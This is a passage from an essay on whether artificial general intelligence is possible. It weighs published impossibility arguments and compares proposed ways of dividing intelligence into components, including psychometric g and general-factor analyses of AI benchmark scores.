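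The physicists Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) apply Gödel's theorem to physics in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They argue that no algorithm can capture all of physical reality, and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation. If they were right, Deutsch's principle would be in doubt. But a process can be easy to simulate even when no algorithm can answer every question about it. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a simple rule. No algorithm can work out for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, yet any laptop can run the game exactly, one step at a time.

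### The claim that nobody can model the mind

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith first argued in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that the obstacle lies in the mathematics of living systems. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model of something. The human brain and body form what they call a complex system, which constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, never settles into a stable state and behaves differently in different contexts. Mathematics can describe such systems only partly and for limited purposes. They hold that the only way to engineer humanlike intelligence is to emulate the whole human system in software, and they conclude that AGI, like a perpetual motion machine, is impossible to build.

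Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average over all players grows by 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a loss of about 5% per round. Almost every player's money shrinks towards zero, while a few very lucky players keep the average up.

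Developers use a machine learning program's average error on a set of examples to estimate its error on new cases. The estimate is reliable only if the new cases come from the same fixed distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that no sample from the past can represent. If so, low error in training and testing would not guarantee low error on new cases.

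But the lack of a guarantee does not mean that the program will fail. People have no guarantee either, and they too have only the past to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are also strict materialists, so on their own view a physical system already copes with an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical model of that world or of itself. They would have to explain why a machine needs such a model when a brain does not.

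Non-ergodicity alone does not make something impossible to model either. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, and two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, so their argument has to depend on complexity.

#### Rapaport's two meanings of "cannot"

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023), a detailed reply to Landgrebe and Smith's book, separates the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, and they write that they mean impossibility of the kind Turing proved for the problem of deciding which programs stop, but they offer no such proof. Their evidence is a long survey of existing methods and projects that fall short, and the opinions of the physicists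 Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not happen. Rapaport points out that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus. A textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite also describes such systems as algorithmic.

Rapaport also doubts that a perfect model is necessary. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents would be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith also give examples of machines that miss a pun or respond to an emergency with a routine question, but people do both.

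An incomplete model may even be better than a complete one. A hot-air balloon pilot needs to know the temperature and pressure of the gas, and a list of what every atom is doing would only get in the way. Rapaport argues that all thinking leaves out most of the world, because a mind that tried to take in everything could never act. Rapaport compares the book's argument to a proof that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

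This reply depends on how good an incomplete model can get, and Rapaport gives no figure for that. Small errors in a model of a chaotic system grow quickly, as they do in weather forecasts. But a machine that keeps observing the world can correct its errors and does not have to predict the distant future from a single starting point.

#### Their answer to the argument from physics

Landgrebe and Smith also respond to Deutsch's principle about simulating physical systems. Even if this conjecture is true, they argue, a simulation requires the right equations and the exact starting state. For a brain, that would mean the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that constantly affect them. Nobody has this information or any way to get it. Their objection is that nobody can obtain the equations for a complex system, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable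 if the equations were known.

That is a large concession, because it makes the obstacle a lack of information. The figure of 10²⁶ assumes that the description must go down to single particles. The fruit fly model worked with a much coarser description, though nobody knows whether that level of detail would be enough for a human brain.

Landgrebe and Smith's last objection is that an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment. The same is true of a person. A simulated brain would handle surprises as well as the original, and a humanlike machine does not have to do better.

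Critics have a stronger case against the popular argument that a big enough neural network can reproduce intelligent behaviour. The argument relies on a theorem that mathematicians proved around 1989. It shows that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, provided that the inputs stay within fixed bounds and the network is large enough. But the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training on a limited set of examples will find them, and it assumes a fixed function to approximate. It removes one possible obstacle, that networks might be unable to represent what a mind does, but leaves open whether they can learn to do it.

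Landgrebe and Smith also argue that test scores exaggerate what AI systems can do. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and leading models could reproduce some of the answers from memory. Memorised answers inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests do not show that machines lack an ability. They predict that machines will fail on tests that constantly use new material absent from their training. Experiments can check this prediction, unlike their claim about all possible mathematics.

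### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present what they describe as a formal proof that machine learning cannot feasibly produce humanlike AI. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They argue that her task is still intractable. It is possible in principle, but the time and other resources it takes grow so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever finish.

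The proof concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. The engineer receives samples of situations paired with what people did in them. For each situation s, a set B(s) contains the behaviours that would count as humanlike, and B is the set of all behaviours available. Given the samples and a maximum length K, the engineer has to find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

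The left side is the probability that A does something humanlike in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess would do so. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are humanlike, A has to produce a humanlike behaviour slightly more than 5% of the time. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n, the size of the description of a situation, increases, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer may also fail often, as long as the chance of success shrinks no faster than that. This is a very low standard, so if even this task were intractable, achieving real humanlike behaviour would seem hopeless.

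Van Rooij and colleagues use a technique called reduction to show that it is intractable. A reduction shows that a fast method for one problem would also give a fast method for another problem already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. It provides samples of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either some short, efficient program always predicts the label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to work out which is true.

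Now suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. The reduction works as follows:

1. Treat each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour". There are two behaviours and one is right, so a random guess succeeds half the time.
2. Run the learning method on the samples and get back a short program.
3. Try that program on new samples. If it clearly beats a coin toss, a good short program exists. If repeated runs never produce such a program, none exists.

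The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of scheduling, packing and routing problems that have no known fast solution. Most computer scientists believe, without proof, that no such method exists. If they are right, no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists either.

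#### The two distributions

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a gap in the first step. The proof uses the letter D for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce their problem, D is the distribution of situations and human behaviour. In the formal proof, D can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. The reduction needs the second meaning, because the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from anywhere. But a method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on arbitrary strings of bits, in which case it would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

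In Guerzhoy's view, van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce. Computer scientists had known this in broad terms since the 1980s. A good cryptographic function, for instance, is easy to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples of its output. Human behaviour has far more structure than that output. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities that random dots lack.

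Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would lead to false conclusions. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the right label for a photograph", every step still holds, and it follows that no computer can feasibly learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones, which is trivial. A general problem can be intractable while many particular cases of it are easy, so a proof that human behaviour is among the hard cases has to use some fact about human behaviour.

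Repairing the proof looks difficult because it would require an exact mathematical definition of humanlike behaviour, which nobody has. A repaired proof would also have to account for the assumptions built into learning programs, called inductive biases. Image networks learn well partly because their design assumes that nearby pixels belong together, and some other design might suit human behaviour equally well.

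Guerzhoy considers one promising way to repair the argument. People can carry out algorithms, so human behaviour may contain patterns as hard to learn as the output of any algorithm. But people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. Learning becomes much easier if the data include the written steps, and without them the problem may be hard only because useful information is missing. Nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but that does not show that people are hard to imitate.

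Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning humanlike behaviour is feasible. The question is open again, as it was before 2024. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, also published the reply in 2026. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), members of the original group still treat the intractability of AGI as established and expect the sun to die before machine learning produces it. They give no new argument that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

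Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process can produce beings with human-level language in a feasible amount of time, then the existence of such beings means that either the usual belief about NP-hard problems is wrong or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described makes the second option less absurd than it sounds. The argument does not directly challenge the 2024 theorem, which is about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution had no examples to copy. But it does count against the stronger claim that every route to humanlike intelligence is intractable.

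### The sense of what matters

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligent behaviour depends on a background of skills, bodily habits and shared customs that nobody can write down as facts and rules. A driver who follows the rule "stop at a red light" also has to know what to do when the light is broken or a police officer waves the traffic on. Adding a rule for each exception does not help much, because the new rules have exceptions too, and something has to determine which rule applies. People rarely notice the problem because they usually see at once what matters in a situation. Dreyfus concluded that a program made of explicit rules would never match human intelligence.

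This was good criticism of the AI of its time, which consisted largely of rules that programmers wrote by hand. But it applies to all computers only if a computer has to have the background in the form of written rules, and a neural network does not. It follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, none of which are about traffic lights. Anything it knows about traffic was learned from examples and is spread across its weights. Turing had drawn a similar distinction in 1950 between rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, and laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works. People may obey laws of behaviour without having a complete set of rules of conduct.

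Dreyfus took neural networks more seriously than rule-based systems, but doubted that they would generalise as people do. In a 2007 essay he suggested that a machine would need a model of a very humanlike body, including its needs, pleasures, pains and ways of moving, before the things that matter to people would matter to it. He thought such an attempt very unlikely to succeed. However, his argument describes what would have to be built without proving that nobody can build it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related objection, which he called the frame problem, about how hard it is to find what is relevant.

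#### The argument from living things

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, defend a much stronger claim, that agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational. They argue that an algorithm works in a small world where someone has already defined the problem and decided which information counts. Living things, from bacteria to people, have to turn a large and poorly defined world into problems they can solve. They can do this because they constantly build and repair themselves, so some things help or harm them. *Varieties of agency*, a 2025 editorial, sums up their conclusion that algorithms have no context in which anything could be relevant to them, and so have no genuine cognition or agency.

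Perhaps no fixed list of rules about relevance could cover every situation, but it does not follow that no computation could produce the ability to pick out what is relevant, which Jaeger and colleagues need for their argument. A simulation of a bacterium would contain rules for molecules and none for relevance, yet if those rules were accurate enough, the simulated bacterium would still swim towards simulated sugar. To block this reply, Jaeger and colleagues would have to show that the chemistry of living cells does something uncomputable, and no experiment has found that it does.

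One argument against humanlike intelligence in machines draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that an organism's parts produce one another in a closed loop that no computer program can fully model. But in 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart described a loop of this kind in a standard mathematical language for writing programs, which suggests that the loop is computable.

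Jaeger and colleagues might answer that nothing really matters to a simulated bacterium, because it cannot die. That may be true, but the objection is then no longer about anything a machine would fail to do. It also depends on the assumption that machines cannot be alive. Landgrebe and Smith make the same assumption, and Rapaport objects that people once defined machines as unthinking in much the same way. If general intelligence turned out to require having something at stake, engineers could try to build machines that have to maintain themselves.

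In a related thought experiment, the Chinese room (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook to answer written Chinese questions as well as a Chinese speaker would. He concluded that handling symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. Because the answers are that good, the argument concerns what a machine understands and sets no limit on how well it can perform.

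### Who poses the problems

Roitblat objects to the way people currently build AI. In Roitblat's account, a well-structured problem, such as chess, has a definite test for a solution, a known set of possible states, and a known set of moves between them. Most problems outside games and textbooks have none of these, and much of the work of solving them is finding a useful way to describe them. For example, anyone who passed school algebra can calculate with E = mc², but it took Einstein to see that mass and energy are related in that way.

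People do most of this work for present systems, and Roitblat calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt". For example, a 2024 trial compared doctors using a language model with the same model working alone. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the instructions for the model on its own, while the doctors wrote theirs in minutes. Roitblat thinks the trial mainly compared good instructions with bad ones.

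Roitblat's other main example concerns insight. A chessboard's 64 squares can be covered by 32 dominoes, each covering two squares. If two opposite corners are removed, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could establish this by trying every arrangement, but it would have to start again for a bigger board. A person may notice that every domino covers one dark square and one light square, and that opposite corners have the same colour. Removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. The same reasoning applies to any larger board missing two opposite corners.

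Roitblat argues that no step-by-step procedure leads to insights like this, because until the solver sees the problem in the right way, no step measurably brings the answer closer. In 2025 Roitblat expected current systems to repeat insights they had found on the web but not to solve insight problems with no known answer. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the proofs of long-open theorems that AI found in 2026. But AI still depends partly on people, who usually choose which theorems are worth proving.

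Roitblat's evidence is that nobody knows a general method for insight. This doesn't show that insight is beyond every algorithm, which would make it a fundamental barrier, because by Rapaport's distinction a method that nobody knows may still exist. A program can search for new ways to describe a problem, although this is usually much harder than searching for solutions within one description. People also depend on others to pose problems for them. Children spend years on questions, notation and corrections that teachers supply, and few adults ever formulate a new problem in physics. Roitblat concludes that general intelligence "may be achievable", but that it needs inventions that are very difficult to predict.

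### Sorting the arguments

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper classifies objections to language models by the limit they invoke. A critic may hold that a task is uncomputable, that it would take too long to compute, that no feasible amount of data is enough to learn it, that the network cannot represent the solution, or that the task is not computation at all. Many objections are about learning, even when they are worded as claims of impossibility. The same mismatch appears when the arguments here are sorted by the three meanings of "barrier": fundamental, requiring too many resources, or not yet solved.

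| Argument | What its authors claim | What their evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | A fundamental barrier | No barrier, unless people can know that their own reasoning is consistent |
| Faizal, Krauss and colleagues | A fundamental barrier in physics | No barrier, since undecidable questions do not prevent simulation |
| Jaeger and colleagues | A fundamental barrier in living things | An unsolved problem, unless cells do something uncomputable |
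| Landgrebe and Smith | A fundamental barrier in mathematics | An unsolved problem, and perhaps a very costly one |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | A task that is possible but far too costly | That cost for learning arbitrary patterns, but not for learning human behaviour |
| Dreyfus | A limit on programs made of explicit rules | An impractical method, with others still open |
| Roitblat | A limit of current and foreseeable systems | An unsolved problem |

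## How general intelligence is divided into components

Step 2 of the argument, that the mind divides into components, needs a list of those components. Researchers have drawn up such lists from people's test scores, from experiments on how people think, from programs that imitate human thinking, and from what young children can do. Jeff Clune has compiled a much longer list of building blocks for engineers. Most of the lists include perception and memory, but reasoning is a component in some lists and not in others.

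### What test scores reveal

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists usually measure this with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation across a wide range of human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

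Some pairs of tests correlate more closely than others. People with large vocabularies do especially well at reading comprehension, and people who can rotate shapes in their heads do especially well at imagining how paper will fold. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce such a pattern. For these four tests, it would probably give a verbal factor and a spatial factor, with a weaker correlation between the two.

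Psychologists argued for most of the twentieth century about how many factors make up intelligence. Spearman emphasised a single general factor, while Louis Thurstone argued in 1938 for several separate abilities. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge, and his student John Horn added further abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data. He arranged the results in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle and many narrow skills at the bottom.

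The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model combines this work, although Horn never accepted the general factor at the top. The model now includes about 16 broad abilities, and the designers of most major clinical intelligence tests use it as a guide.

CHC has a great deal of data behind it, but the data are about how people differ. An ability that everyone has to the same degree has no effect on correlations, so factor analysis cannot find it. For example, nearly every adult knows that a cup pushed off a table will fall, so a test of this would not distinguish between people or reveal a factor. Yet a robot might lack this knowledge completely. A list of the ways people differ can therefore leave out abilities that a machine needs.

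### Ten components and a score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues turned CHC into the scoring scheme that Khoja and Hiscott used. The scheme has ten components worth 10% each and uses a well-educated adult as the standard.

| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
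| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, understanding others' beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in current use | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, avoiding made-up facts | 4% | 4% |
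| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe narrow tasks and give examples instead of using a fixed set of questions. A person then judges whether a system can do each task, using the best tests available at the time. One example is planning a 14-day trip to three cities with limited flights and a friend to meet on certain dates. They usually treat a good score on an existing set of questions as necessary but not sufficient, because such sets rarely cover the whole task. To catch systems that have trained on very similar questions, they advise graders to rephrase the questions or use different ones.

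This makes the scheme harder to cheat, but two careful graders can reach different totals. For example, GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this ability with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to notice when the rule changes. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave their own version of this test and two other psychological tests to ten models, including GPT-5. The models did best on the card sorting, where several reached the human range.

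The equal weights also apply only at the top level. Planning counts for 1% of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole cognitive profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the use of an average.

In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The following month, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without naming a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares the model against many proposed tests. It reports strong results in reasoning, software and science, but finds that nobody had directly tested the model on some of the other proposed dimensions and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

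### Google DeepMind's faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, based their list on laboratory experiments, brain scans, computer models and studies of patients. The patient studies are useful because brain damage can remove one ability and spare another. For example, some people with amnesia get better at a new skill with practice even though they cannot remember practising, which suggests that learning skills and learning facts are separate abilities.

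The framework, from Google DeepMind, has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between ideas

It adds two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which need several of the basic ones at once.

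Burnell and colleagues define each faculty by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Psychologists usually separate short-term from long-term memory, but this framework treats these as mechanisms of the human brain and considers only how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues do separate them, and they regard rereading a very long transcript as a workaround for missing long-term memory. The same system could therefore do fairly well on memory under the first scheme and score zero under the second.

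The proposed evaluation has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, with questions that its developers have never seen and an independent group checking the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty, and report the ten percentages as a profile.

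The human sample improves on a single grader's idea of an educated adult. But a system that beat the median person on all ten faculties would be far from typical. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would do that. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the share would be larger, though still a minority. An ordinary person scores below the median on some faculties, and a humanlike machine could too.

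Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems, and they consider existing tests inadequate for several faculties. Burnell and Kelly's *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The organisers planned to announce the results on 1 June 2026.

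The framework also recommends testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, even though the score then depends partly on the software around the model. One example is ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. So a score on a reasoning test can depend heavily on a form of memory.

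### The Common Model of Cognition

A cognitive architecture is a program that tries to reproduce the fixed machinery behind all human thinking. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who had spent decades building such programs, published the points they agreed on. Researchers now call these points the Common Model of Cognition.

The model has five modules. Perception takes in information and the motor module controls action. One long-term memory holds facts, and another holds skills as rules about what to do in which situation. Working memory holds whatever the mind is currently dealing with and connects the other four. When a driver sees a red light, perception puts a description of it into working memory. The description matches a rule in the memory for skills, and the rule may fetch a fact or trigger a command to brake. One such cycle takes about 50 milliseconds.

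In this model, reasoning, planning and language are long sequences of these cycles, using whatever facts and skills the person has learned, and have no modules of their own. If the model is right, an engineer who tries to build a separate reasoning block has misunderstood what reasoning is. The model also specifies how its modules connect, which a list of abilities does not, so it partly answers step 4, assembly. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) likewise treated ways of combining separate AI abilities as a research priority in its own right.

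Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the connections in 2021, using brain scans of 200 people who did seven different tasks. They matched each module to brain regions and worked out which regions should influence which others. They then compared the Common Model with six rival designs, three that arranged the regions in a hierarchy and three in which a central hub communicated with all the rest. The Common Model fitted the scans best on every task. This is good evidence against the six rivals, but the best of seven models can still be wrong, and the result depends on having matched modules to the right regions.

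### What children start with

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman listed ingredients that they thought the neural networks of the time lacked. Two came from research on infants. Babies have some intuitive physics, such as the expectation that solid objects do not pass through each other, and some intuitive psychology, such as the expectation that people act to reach goals. The other ingredients were building models of what causes what, combining known parts into new ideas, using past learning to learn faster, and reaching good conclusions quickly. Lake and colleagues left open whether engineers should build these in or have machines learn them.

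Their best-known example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. After about 924 hours of practice, a DeepMind program scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player did after about two. The gap between people and machines in learning from few attempts has since narrowed greatly. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, though only after training on far more material than anyone could read.

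Factor analysis would miss abilities that nearly everyone has, such as intuitive physics. But Hendrycks and colleagues include intuitive physics, in questions about common sense and about whether a video is physically plausible, so their list is broader than the human tests it is based on.

### Where the lists disagree

| Ability | *A Definition of AGI* | DeepMind's framework | Common Model | Lake and colleagues |
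|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor skill | Left out, apart from moving a pointer | Part of generation | A module | No separate entry |
| Metacognition | No separate entry | A basic faculty | No agreed module | No separate entry |
| Social cognition | Spread over knowledge, vision and reasoning | A composite faculty | No agreed module | Intuitive psychology |
| Speed | A tenth of the score | Reported separately | A fixed cycle time | Fast inference |

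Some of these differences reflect the purposes of the lists more than views about the mind. Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body, so a system could score 100% on their measure and be unable to pick up a cup. Burnell and colleagues left speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want evaluators to measure it, since a self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late is useless. They omitted creativity because it is hard to isolate, although they cover some of the abilities behind it.

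The disagreement about metacognition matters more, because a system that cannot tell what it knows from what it is guessing has a serious weakness. *A Definition of AGI* covers one result of that weakness, made-up facts, under memory retrieval, while the DeepMind framework counts knowledge of one's own thinking as a separate ability. The number of components that remain unsolved therefore depends on which list is used.

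### Following a film

Suppose a film opens with a woman hiding a letter behind a clock while her brother is out of the room, and he later searches her desk for it. To follow this, a viewer has to recognise the woman when she reappears in a different coat, which Hendrycks and colleagues would call visual processing, and make out her words over the music, which they would call auditory processing. Understanding why someone might hide a letter takes general knowledge, and keeping up with a conversation takes working memory. The viewer also has to realise that the brother does not know where the letter is, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as reasoning. They class answering questions about a long film as working memory and remembering its plot the following week as long-term storage.

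DeepMind's list also includes attention, which the viewer needs to notice the clock and ignore the wallpaper, and the brother's mistake comes under social cognition. In the Common Model, sights and sounds enter working memory, and the rest of the process consists of repeated exchanges between working memory and the two long-term memories.

If a system cannot explain why the brother searched the desk, a tester cannot tell from the wrong answer alone which component failed. The system may have missed the clock, forgotten it, or failed to consider what the brother knew. The tester could supply a written description of the opening scene and see whether the answer improved.

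Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar with a test of working memory. The player opens boxes in search of hidden tokens and loses points for reopening boxes that cannot contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so the hard part for them was remembering. The models always had the record, but several still scored near zero on the harder picture version. When the researchers added text to the pictures, GPT-5's score in one comparison rose from 0.631 to 0.989, although the text contained no new information. The human sample was small, and newer models have come out since. Still, a test that mostly measures memory in people seems to have measured something else in these models, probably how well they extract information from pictures.

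### Is there one general ability?

People's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, so the components of intelligence may not really be separate. The general factor, which Spearman called g, accounts for about 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that independently designed test batteries give almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95.

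This regularity does not show that one ability causes the scores. Researchers often use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of scores that captures the most variance. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the share it captures is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.47, the share is (1 + 9 × 0.47) / 10, or about 52%. Any ten tests with correlations this high give the same share, whatever the reason for the correlations. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, which is a summary of the scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain them. Spearman believed this capacity was real and described it as mental energy.

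Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce the same pattern. For example, three tests could draw on three unrelated mental processes, A, B and C. The verbal test uses A and B, the spatial test B and C, and the number test A and C. If each score is the sum of two equally variable processes, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5 because it has one process in common. The largest component then accounts for two thirds of the variance, although no process is common to all three tests.

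Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed this idea into process overlap theory in 2016. They argue that most tests require executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as skills specific to words, shapes or numbers. Different tests require different but overlapping sets of executive processes. A strong skill cannot fully make up for a weak executive process. If someone loses track of the task on 40% of the questions, even a perfect vocabulary cannot raise the score above 60%. In this theory, g summarizes many processes and does not cause anything.

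Another explanation, called mutualism, is that abilities strengthen each other as they develop. Reading improves vocabulary, for instance, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Correlations between adults' scores are compatible with all these explanations, so they cannot show whether g is a real capacity.

### The general factor in AI benchmarks

AI benchmark scores often have a stronger general factor than human test scores. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounts for about 66% of the variance in the scores of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. Krakauer's own figure is 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

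The research organisation Epoch AI found that benchmarks from different categories have a median correlation of 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* again found that a single dimension describes most of the data. "Claudiness" is a joking name, after Anthropic's Claude models, for the main pattern left over.

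These results do not show that the models share a humanlike general intelligence. If psychologists tested people aged three to thirty together, vocabulary, arithmetic and even height would be strongly correlated, mainly because all of them increase during childhood. Model size could have a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects model size. A statistical model in which size affects several abilities, and those abilities affect the scores, fitted the data better, and the dominant factor disappeared. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, but correcting for release date reduced Krakauer's 90% only to 77%, so date explains only part of the pattern.

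*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors instead of one in the results of 29 older models on 27 tasks. The researchers interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and the basic skill of predicting text. Models given extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, which suggests that improving one ability can harm another. The three factors fitted the data rather poorly, as the researchers expected with so few models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between such studies partly to their choice of tests, and suggests that AI may need a different range of tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

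Krakauer thinks the general factor is now breaking up as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. Krakauer also removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. That average is not evidence of specialisation. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, removing it leaves scores that add up to nearly zero for each model, and this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive, advanced mathematics with advanced science and school arithmetic with programming, are more informative.

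### What this means for the blocks

If one real capacity caused most good performance, the mind would not be much like a set of separate parts. Engineers might then have an easier job, because improving that capacity would improve almost everything. AI systems should also have fairly even ability profiles, but GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

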